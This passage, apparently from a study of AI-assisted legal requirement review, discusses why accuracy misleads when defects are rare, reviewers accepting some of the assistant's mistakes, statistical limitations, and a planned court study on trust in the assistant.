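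The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 6% of the requirements had a defect, so approving everything would match the assisted reviewers' accuracy without catching any defects. The website also marked requirements that reviewers had not reached in time as satisfied. This was usually the right verdict, so it may have raised the accuracy of reviewers who ran out of time while causing them to miss defects.

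Reviewers corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted mistakes that unassisted reviewers had avoided. The main statistical test pairs reviews by case and treats the 204 pairs as the sample, so it may not account for differences between reviewers as fully as a model with crossed random effects would.

Court staff have more experience than the students and less time per case, so the size of the gain may differ for them. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, long enough to see whether staff come to trust the assistant too much or too little.
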